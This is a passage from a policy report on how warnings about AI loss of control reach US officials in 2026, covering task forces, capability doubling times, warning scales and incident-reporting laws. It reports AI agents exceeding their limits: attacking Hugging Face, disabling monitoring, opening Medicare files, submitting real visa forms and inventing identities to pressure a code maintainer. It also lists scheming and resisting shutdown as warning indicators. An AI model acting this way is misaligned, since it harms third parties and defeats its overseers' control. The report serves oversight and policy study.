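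Several members of Congress admitted that it was badly organised to respond. AI affects defence, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is divided among many committees, and some members worried that a new committee would take work from theirs. The House also had only a few working days left before the elections of 3 November.

### The reasons for not slowing down

Trump dismissed the warnings repeatedly. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he was worried that AI could cause human extinction. He said he wasn't, but he was worried that the country would be "in a very bad position" if it didn't win at AI. Four days later he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

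One of his two reasons was that people would always be able to stop a dangerous system. "We'll have a little gear," he said. Coxon replied that a model is only code and might copy itself to other computers before anyone switched it off. This dispute is about what AI systems will be able to do, so tests and incidents could eventually settle it.

The other reason is competition with China. A president could fully believe Hinton's warning and still think that if the United States slowed down alone, it would hand the technology to a rival. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made this case most directly when he told CNN on 13 September that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China and threaten every American. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* adds that he instead wanted Congress to meet the heads of AI companies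 and treat AI as it had treated earlier technologies.

This is a serious objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker answer to the July letter, which asked for safeguards that countries would adopt together. It also doesn't explain why American firms shouldn't have to report accidents. Trump seems to have accepted part of this, because he and Xi Jinping agreed that AI needed safety measures when Xi visited Washington later that month (iDNES.cz, 2026).

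Sacks also argued that safety was the developers' responsibility and that public concern was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Some officials reportedly disagreed. A senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Bessent and the Office of the National Cyber Director were the most worried about AI that improves itself without limit, but that "most of the administration is accelerationist" (in favour of faster development). The source is one unnamed person from an industry with its own interests, though Bessent's warning to the banks in April fits that account. The cyber director, Sean Cairncross, didn't show the same worry in public when he spoke at a conference in the week of Coxon's post. He talked about keeping AI out of adversaries' hands and didn't address the loss of control.

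Michael Garcia, who worked on policy at the government's cybersecurity agency until June, suggested one reason when he told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He had also seen technology executives phone Trump when they heard of a policy they disliked, after which the policy was changed or dropped. If Garcia is right, executives who oppose a remedy can reach the president more directly than officials, whose warnings have to pass through several offices.

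### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of AI companies signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls to monitor what their systems can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Kokotajlo testified the next day, so the accord can't have been a response to his testimony.

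On 4 October, Trump announced a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) identifies Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its leader. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vance and Bessent as members, but later reports name only the other four. Bessent's membership matters because he is the senior official whom the Los Angeles Times' source described as most concerned.

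*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) notes that the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore has to work through the powers of its members' own agencies. It adopted its charter at its first meeting on 15 October, for a 120-day term that would end on 12 February 2027. The Singapore broadcaster CNA lists three committees. Michael leads the one on reporting and response, which will design a way for companies to notify the government of breaches and other problems. Kupor leads the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson leads the one on law enforcement and responsibility. Clayton and Cairncross lead a separate group that is putting the accord into effect.

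At that meeting the Force also commissioned a study of AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The council does roughly the job that the President's Science Advisory Committee did for Johnson in 1965. *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (The White House, 2026) describes the council's purpose as strengthening American leadership in science and technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and research with military uses, and "model control and accountability". The meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

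Clayton said that Sacks would lead the study. Sacks had called the concern a panic a month earlier, which is a reason not to let him decide how serious it is. But Reagan's economists were convincing about CFCs in 1987 partly because they had started as sceptics, and Trump will likewise have trouble dismissing a grave danger as activism if Sacks finds one. If Sacks finds none, readers will need to see the evidence and the names of the scientists who assessed it, since that is the result to expect from his earlier remarks.

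The Force's leadership may also affect which dangers it notices, because intelligence agencies exist largely to watch adversaries. The Department of Justice announced its own AI task force on 5 November to deal with the Force. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a plan aimed at foreign governments, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Of the three subjects of the science council's study, only model control is mainly about a danger that doesn't come from an adversary.

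Kupor has said that the government won't just take companies at their word. In an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check for themselves. He also repeated the argument that slowing down in the US would not stop adversaries.

On 3 December members of the Force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set deadlines. By the end of 2026 each company is to have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will check that its models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration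 officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). American policy on carbon dioxide went decades without deadlines like these. But the companies choose their own auditors, and the White House statement mentioned no penalty for missing a deadline.

iDNES.cz wrote on 4 December that Trump still did not share the fears and maintained that nobody could hold the technology back.

### Which route moved whom?

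Anthropic's private briefings about Mythos got the fastest response, apparently within days, and it came from officials with the power to act. The briefings were about hacking, a danger that agencies already understood and could test for themselves. Private warnings that people might lose control of AI have had no comparable effect, even though some of the same officials heard them. The European campaigner who briefs ministers' advisers had noticed the same difference in how officials respond to the two warnings. Private access may therefore matter less than whether the person briefed has a department, a budget and a test for the problem.

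Public alarm moved Congress. Earlier working groups on AI had produced road maps and basic proposals, but Coxon's post brought a rush of proposals within three days. Nearly all of it was talk, and calling for a special session is about as easy for a politician as signing ControlAI's statement was. None of the bills looked close to passing before the House left to campaign.

It is harder to say whether alarm moved the president. The accord came three weeks after Coxon's post, and the Force less than a week after that. Nothing comparable had happened in the previous twenty months. But in the same period the heads of the companies had asked for a slower pace, Xi was visiting, OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and voters were angry about data centres and worried about their jobs just before an election. Trump explained his own views the same way throughout. Most likely, he responded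 to the alarm without accepting the warning, by choosing measures that the companies would agree to and that didn't require him to say he had been wrong. Carter, by contrast, may well have believed the warning but did little about fuel.

Years of reports and statements contributed to the effect of Coxon's social media post by making the idea of losing control of AI familiar enough for a congressman to understand the post. However, no American decision of 2026 can be clearly traced to the International AI Safety Report. Lieu also had a bill to promote that same week. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used the term on 9 September, writing that the "AI policy window is open, for now" and that his company intended to use it.

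The window may stay open slightly longer in Congress than Lehane expected. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Democrats won majorities in both chambers on 3 November, and many of them had promised to take up AI in 2027. Late that month, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned publicly that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari's reply that action "can't wait until 2027". The new Congress doesn't sit until January, and Trump can veto whatever it passes.

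## Can the channels keep pace with AI development?

The new Congress will sit in January 2027, almost four months after Jacob Coxon's post. According to several recent estimates, the length of task that the best AI systems can complete doubles in about that time. A warning about AI can therefore go out of date before it reaches anyone with the power to act, which was only a small risk for the warning about carbon dioxide.

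### Carbon dioxide and AI on the same clock

The page Press wrote to Carter in 1977 would have needed only two changes by the time Hansen testified in 1988. Carbon dioxide in the air had risen 5%, from about 334 parts per million to about 351, so Press would have had to change his figure for the increase over the pre-industrial level from 12% to 18%. He would also have wanted to change the range of warming, which Charney's group had narrowed in the meantime.

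AI has no single measurement like this. The closest is the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes at a stated success rate. METR publishes the best-known series, which uses mostly software tasks and usually a 50% success rate. If time horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. With a doubling time of four months, they rise 5% in about nine days, double in about the 120-day term of the Super Intelligence Force, and grow eightfold in the year between two annual reports.

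Publication delays widen the gap. The 2026 International AI Safety Report covers evidence from before December 2025. If the next edition appears in February 2027, officials who consult the current one just before then will be using evidence at least fourteen months old, from when time horizons were about an eleventh as long. Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* dates from July 2025, and its successor may not appear until 2029. Four years of the same trend would be twelve doublings, an increase by a factor of about 4,000, which is large enough to doubt that anyone can project the trend that far.

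### How reliable are the doubling times?

Published estimates of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles differ by more than a factor of two. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), gives 4.2 months for METR's tasks at a success rate of 80%. Bengio and colleagues write that the coding tasks AI agents can reliably complete grew from under 10 minutes to about half an hour in a year, which is at least a tripling and implies a doubling time of about seven and a half months or less.

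| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Growth in 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 2.5 times |
| AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 7 times | 1.9 times |
| METR, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 1.5 times |
| Implied by Bengio and colleagues | 7.6 months or less | At least 3 times | At least 1.4 times |

METR's measurements have also reached their ceiling. The group considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and could say only that an early version of Mythos managed at least 16. The series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since Mythos appeared, which is what officials have wanted to know. In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut amounts to less than six weeks of growth at the four-month rate.

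Other measures have risen more slowly. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article of September 2026. Bengio and colleagues note that systems which answer expert questions in mathematics still struggle to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in long tasks. A system that can complete tasks eight times as long is also not necessarily eight times as dangerous. Physicists can calculate how much heat extra carbon dioxide traps, but nobody has a similar formula for how much danger a longer time horizon adds.

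These are good reasons not to give a minister a precise doubling time. But yearly reports are still too infrequent, because even at the slowest rate estimated in the table, a year-old figure is wrong by a factor of about three.

### Which parts of a warning age quickly?

Descriptions of what AI systems can do go out of date fastest. Dario Amodei told a Senate committee in 2023 that AI could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. By February 2026 the evidence was more ambiguous. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. An official still relying on the 2023 testimony would have needed a new briefing.

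Descriptions of incentives and oversight stay accurate much longer. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that lets its newest system automate most of its research because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise do so first. The system seems to behave well, but evaluators don't believe they could tell if it were lying. Some employees are worried and don't know which official to contact. None of this depends on how capable models were in 2024, and Kokotajlo described much the same problems to senators two years later.

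A slow assessment can still explain why companies cut corners and why tests miss things. Officials need a faster source mainly for measurements and incident reports.

### Updates between reports

Bengio's team issues short updates between editions, and two of them appeared in the autumn of 2025. The first came more than eight months, or about two doublings, after the January 2025 edition. The team collects other people's results rather than running tests, and it publishes for everyone, so no particular official has to respond.

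Updates could come more often, but with less checking. A full edition goes first to outside specialists and then to a wider group of reviewers. Skipping either round would save a few weeks but remove people who might have caught a mistake.

### Warning levels for loss of control

Intelligence agencies often list the signs that would precede an attack, then watch for them. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) adapted this method for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They call a worrying type of behaviour an "indicator" and documented evidence of it an "indication".

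They propose seven indicators. **Scheming** is covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply, **deception** is causing people to believe false things, and **manipulation** is exploiting vulnerable users or operators. **Self-preserving behaviour** includes resisting shutdown or correction. **Unauthorised resource acquisition** is obtaining access, permissions or help that the operator did not allow. **Model and behaviour drift** is a gradual loss of safe behaviour after release.

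The remaining indicator is **goal misgeneralisation**, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and carried on to the right.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then set out a baseline and five levels of severity.

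| Level | Typical evidence |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across real incidents, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
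| 5, emergency | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and harm occurs on a large scale |

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the problem. They can intervene and correct course at Level 3, but may start to lose that ability at Level 4. A warning that arrives only at Level 4 may therefore be too late, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that such systems might already be in wide use by then.

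The Institute for Security and Technology first rated a set of real events that summer, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). It placed the Hugging Face attack and two other groups of incidents at Level 2. One of these incidents took place during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. An Anthropic agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. The Institute for Security and Technology found three indicators in this case (deception, manipulation and unauthorised resource acquisition), but the description of Level 4 includes three indicators in a single case. A case may have to meet several of the Level 4 conditions at once, but the wording doesn't make this clear. If careful readers can rate the same event as Level 2 or Level 4, a government couldn't yet attach automatic consequences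 to the scale.

The institute can apply the framework quickly, and its analysis came out two days after the British report. But it depends on companies and testers to disclose incidents, and the earliest of the Anthropic incidents dated from April, nearly four months earlier. The institute publishes its ratings for policymakers and developers, none of whom has to act when the level rises. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposed a different scale, which runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control, so officials could also receive ratings of the same incident on two different scales.

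### Preparing for an emergency

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed that the US government find out about AI dangers for itself, through regular interviews with AI company employees, a hotline staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. A preparedness unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers, and officials would write and rehearse plans for particular scenarios. The United States has since adopted only parts of the proposal, mostly in voluntary form.

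In October 2026 the federal agencies NIST (technical standards), NSA and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. The agencies ask companies that train and test advanced AI agents to limit what the agents can reach, monitor them, build ways to shut them down quickly and run drills. They define a "control incident" as significant action that an AI agent takes without instruction and that breaks the limits its operator set. They also ask companies to track near-misses, events that could have become control incidents but didn't.

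A case that Anthropic disclosed that month shows the definition's purpose. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model in testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, filing 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody had attacked anything and the department processed none of the applications, so an agency looking for hackers might have ignored the case.

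The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that, under the guidance, companies would voluntarily share details of control incidents and near-misses with NIST and the NSA, in addition to any legally required reports. Each company is also supposed to score the severity of its own incidents, but the agencies left a common set of scores for future work, so companies may rate similar incidents differently until then. The Super Intelligence Force was still working on national reporting standards in mid-November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

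China has more of the structure in place. Zhang and colleagues describe official guidance from September 2025 that sorts AI security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guidance divides the response into preparation, monitoring and early warning, rescue, and recovery, as Chinese emergency law does for earthquakes and epidemics. AI providers are meant to monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically and in real time. But most of these measures target harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes.

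No government channel could be fast enough to stop an attack by AI agents once it is under way. Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack lists roughly 17,600 actions in four and a half days, about one every 22 seconds. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants at a federal workshop also warned that failures might unfold faster than people could react. Companies therefore need automatic shutdowns to stop such an attack. A warning to government can help other companies and agencies prepare for the next one.

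### Deciding the response in advance

Governments could save time by agreeing beforehand how they will respond to a particular event. Reagan's 1987 plan for CFCs did this by making each cut automatic unless enough countries voted to stop it.

AI companies' frontier safety policies already state what precautions they will take when a model reaches a given level of capability. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. The European Union's code of practice also asks developers to define a level that no current model has reached and to estimate when their models might pass the highest level, which gives officials time to plan. But the developer usually runs the tests and decides whether a model has reached a given level.

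Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that these policies also give too little guidance on what everyone else should do if prevention fails. He proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of a company's control without becoming any more capable. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of essential services and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans before any crisis and might find, for example, that two agencies each expected the other to tell the electricity companies.

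The registry is only a proposal, and Mengesha explains why companies might resist it. A written trigger limits managers' freedom when a competitor is catching up, while the benefits of being prepared go mostly to other people. He suggests that companies post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. He also cites laboratory games about climate change in which players had to contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. Contributions collapsed when players didn't know how much was needed, even though they understood the stakes. Knowing what others will do might help, but a registry can't reduce uncertainty about where the true danger point lies.

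The US government's own triggers are not publicly known. According to an article published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said agencies had finished, by 1 August 2026, a framework for reviewing models before release. The agencies had not published its wording, so outsiders couldn't tell whether any test result would delay a release.

### A weekly council

The fastest channel on offer is a weekly meeting of a proposed AI risks council. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 25 August 2026) is an opinion article by a former official who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, the post Jen Easterly held when IT Brew (2023) quoted her. The article proposes that the council bring together technical leaders from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI with senior intelligence and security officials. Members would examine incidents, near-misses and new capabilities,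 including intelligence about models from China. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what the government should do if it were true.

After each meeting, the council would produce a classified assessment setting out the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says the plan needs no new agency or law. She bases it on a partnership she ran at CISA, in which competing technology companies shared information about threats. That partnership had no fixed schedule, and nobody was required to act.

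The meetings would be frequent enough to keep up with the technology. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow by about 4% between meetings, so each briefing would be about as current as a nine-year-old description of carbon dioxide was in 1986. Making one official responsible would also answer Schlesinger's 1977 objection that the problem was not yet the president's job. But this official would stand between the president and the warnings, as Ehrlichman, Schlesinger and Sununu each did with a warning about carbon dioxide. A president who preferred not to hear about the risk could stop every assessment at once by appointing someone who agreed with him.

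### Does speed make warnings worse?

Critics of faster channels can point to the Mythos case, in which a finding of weaknesses may have become a claim of a break-in. The law and national security website Lawfare argues that the administration then came close to overreacting. Some officials suggested strict licensing before release, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, called for a system modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

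More frequent reports also produce more false alarms, even if each report is just as careful. Suppose 2% of assessments contain a serious false alarm. A body that reports once a year would raise one about every fifty years, while a council that reports weekly would raise about one a year. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Memories of the 2009 swine flu alarm probably made some European officials doubt warnings about coronavirus.

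Supporters can reply that a weekly council could also correct itself within a week, whereas a mistake in an annual report may stand until the next edition. They can also propose matching the response to the quality of the evidence. A doubtful signal might justify another round of testing, which costs little, while a licensing law could wait for a fuller review. Lawfare's own argument also supports planning ahead, which reduces the need to improvise during a scare. It held that improvised reactions go too far, and that some defences, such as vaccines and stockpiles, take too long to improvise at all.

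The reply is more convincing for responses than for evidence. A quick review can be a good one. In 1979, Charney's group took less than a week to produce an estimate that scientists used for decades. But the group was reviewing climate models that two teams had spent years developing, and its members had no product to protect. A weekly council would often review test results that were only a few days old, with the companies that produced them present.

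## What does secrecy do when companies hold the evidence?

The companies would have to be present because they hold most of the evidence. Governments never depended on industry like this for climate measurements. Charles David Keeling worked at a public research institution and published his carbon dioxide readings, so other scientists could check what Revelle's subpanel told President Johnson in 1965. Exxon later took its own measurements from a tanker, but even if it had kept them secret, the US government would still have known that carbon dioxide was accumulating.

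Outsiders can test an AI model once it is on sale. But much of the alarming behaviour seen in 2026 appeared before then, in tests of systems that only the developer could use, and the developer's staff decided what to write down and whom to tell. An official who wants to know whether AI is becoming harder to control has to ask the firms that would bear the cost of any new rule.

### Why companies keep it to themselves

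One reason for secrecy is commercial, since a full account of an incident can reveal how a company trains its models and how far ahead of its competitors it is. The AI security company Manifold Security collected 59 public disclosures of AI agents taking harmful actions that their operators did not intend. Only 12% named the exact model and version, and 24% fully explained the root cause, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The list excludes undisclosed incidents, so it may make the industry look more open than it is.

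Some details are also dangerous to publish. If a company explains how its agent got into a system before the owner has fixed the weakness, someone else can get in the same way.

Employment agreements keep staff quiet too. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, expecting to give up most of his family's wealth. The company dropped the threat after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox, but ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover most of what employees know.

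Legal risk also gives companies a reason for secrecy. Criminal law is probably the smaller worry. The main American hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, see no clearly responsible party when an AI system acts by itself. A civil suit is a more realistic threat. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, asking a court to impose penalties and take away any profits from the practices he considers unlawful.

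Bonta built part of his case on OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the company's admission in October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring. A lawyer at another AI company might see this as a reason to admit less, but staying silent is also legally risky, because Bonta accused OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well.

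Bonta's complaint contains the best available figure for how much stays private. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). These figures come from one side of a lawsuit, and some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company had also published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour in September, together with six more incidents. If Bonta's figures are right, a minister's adviser who read everything OpenAI published would have known of about a third of the cases at most.

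### Twelve weeks to tell Australia

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened. The press had reported it by 23 September.

OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish an internal investigation, which took about a month. Before that, the company had taken roughly seven weeks to notice the agent's action. A strict reporting deadline would have shortened the delay during the investigation, but not the time it took to notice the action.

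Fischer and Presta point out that OpenAI also sent its notice to a general public inbox. Whoever opens such an inbox has to recognise, among the complaints and enquiries, that this message needs to reach a minister. In the agency channel, a gatekeeper at least knows which papers should be passed up.

Google took even longer to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test conducted by an outside laboratory. It said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until the *Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

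### Hugging Face, from July to November

In the Hugging Face case, the victim found the intrusion and was the first to publish an account of it. The July dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, *Fortune*'s coverage and the Associated Press.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
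| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports on the attack |
| 30 September | Bonta serves OpenAI with a subpoena |
| By mid-October | The EU's AI Office judges OpenAI's report to it insufficient and opens an investigation |
| 16 November | Bonta sues |

OpenAI reported the attack to the AI Office, the European Commission unit that enforces the AI Act, but Fischer and Presta don't give the date. OpenAI's role was public by 21 July, so American officials could have read about it by then.

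OpenAI moved much faster here than in the Australian case, and it let outsiders investigate. It may have learned from dealing with a public incident, but it also had less choice, because Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed an attack and had records that could have pointed to the attacker. The two cases suggest that a company discloses sooner when someone else holds part of the evidence.

### What the law requires companies to report

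An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about specified safety events within a set time. According to Fischer and Presta, no American federal law clearly imposes one for AI systems that escape their tests, so the binding duties come from three states and the European Union.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control or from stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police |
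| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State government |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights; under the code, also serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the code, depending on the harm | AI Office |

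Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who steals them can run a copy.

The triggers are a bigger weakness than the deadlines. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American definition, mainly because nobody was hurt. California's clause on deceptive models doesn't require an injury, but it excludes tests designed to provoke deception, and a company can dispute whether the risk rose "materially".

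In Europe, the dispute is over whether hacking counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act's list of such incidents arguably doesn't cover the Hugging Face attack. The Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. The code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, gives them five days to report a serious breach after learning that their model was involved. On the Commission's reading, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July.

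None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI announce the Hugging Face attack sooner, since it did so publicly within a day of tracing the attack to its agents. A 72-hour rule would have mattered more in the Australian case, if the event had qualified. But a report under any of these laws would have gone to officials in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union, and the Australian government would have depended on one of them to pass it on.

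The laws also don't guarantee that anyone senior hears of a report. In California the emergency office may forward one to the governor, the legislature or the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. Otherwise the governor receives a yearly summary, starting in 2027, that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. An official in the emergency office therefore decides whether the governor learns of an incident within days or reads about it as part of a total many months later. The reports are also exempt from public records requests.

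One duty in SB 53 suits slow-onset risks better than incident reporting does. The largest developers must send the emergency office summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Incident reports can't replace these summaries, because AI could take over more and more of a company's research without anything going wrong on a particular day. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a national version proposed in October by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, under which firms would tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models.

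### The federal notification protocol

In its first week, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must disclose such incidents at once, and called this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. But it didn't explain how it would check whether companies complied or what would happen if they didn't, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. A week later, its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", Stan reported.

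The system that Emil Michael's committee is designing should cover breaches and also jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Clayton said on 17 October that he wanted the process to be timely and comprehensive. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, he cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making reports mandatory.

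The federal agencies' voluntary guidance from the same month covers far more than the state laws. It defines a control incident as an agent breaking its operator's limits without instruction, even if no injury results. One of the NSA's examples is an agent connecting to systems it has no permission to use. The Medicare, Hugging Face and visa cases would probably all count under this definition. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies left out actions that an outside attacker tricked an agent into taking. An agency that watches for hackers would look for those anyway.

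So American companies must by law report a narrow set of events to state offices, and are asked to report a much broader set to federal agencies. The federal route is also shorter, because the Force answers directly to the president, whereas a report to California's emergency office has to pass through a state government before it reaches Washington. But the Force is temporary and can't require reporting by itself. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime, which would outlast any task force. He thinks the failures happened because the companies set up their tests badly, not because the models outsmarted them, and that cybersecurity standards that are years old would have prevented the failures. Officials would need incident reports to find out whether he is right.

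### Employees who want to warn someone

Employees can still report risks when their company doesn't. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protected them too little because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the dangers they worried about involved legal activity.

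SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable grounds to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and brief their directors every quarter on the reports it receives.

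This protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who comes across something alarming while working on a product would have to rely on more general laws. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In Europe, the existing whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act, but someone worried about a lawful danger is again less protected. The AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025.

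A protected employee can pass on what the company knows but can't easily prove it, because taking documents may break other laws. So the official who receives the warning needs the power to demand the records. Bonta had that power as an attorney general, but a legislator's aide or an adviser to a minister abroad usually doesn't.

### A secret finding about encryption

In December 2026 the confidential route worked largely as its defenders would want. Several AI companies had privately told the American government about weaknesses their models had found in encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages, bank transfers and stored files private. On 2 December the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA published a joint statement confirming that the discoveries affected some cryptography in current use. The agencies judged, "in consultation with these technology companies",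 that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography.

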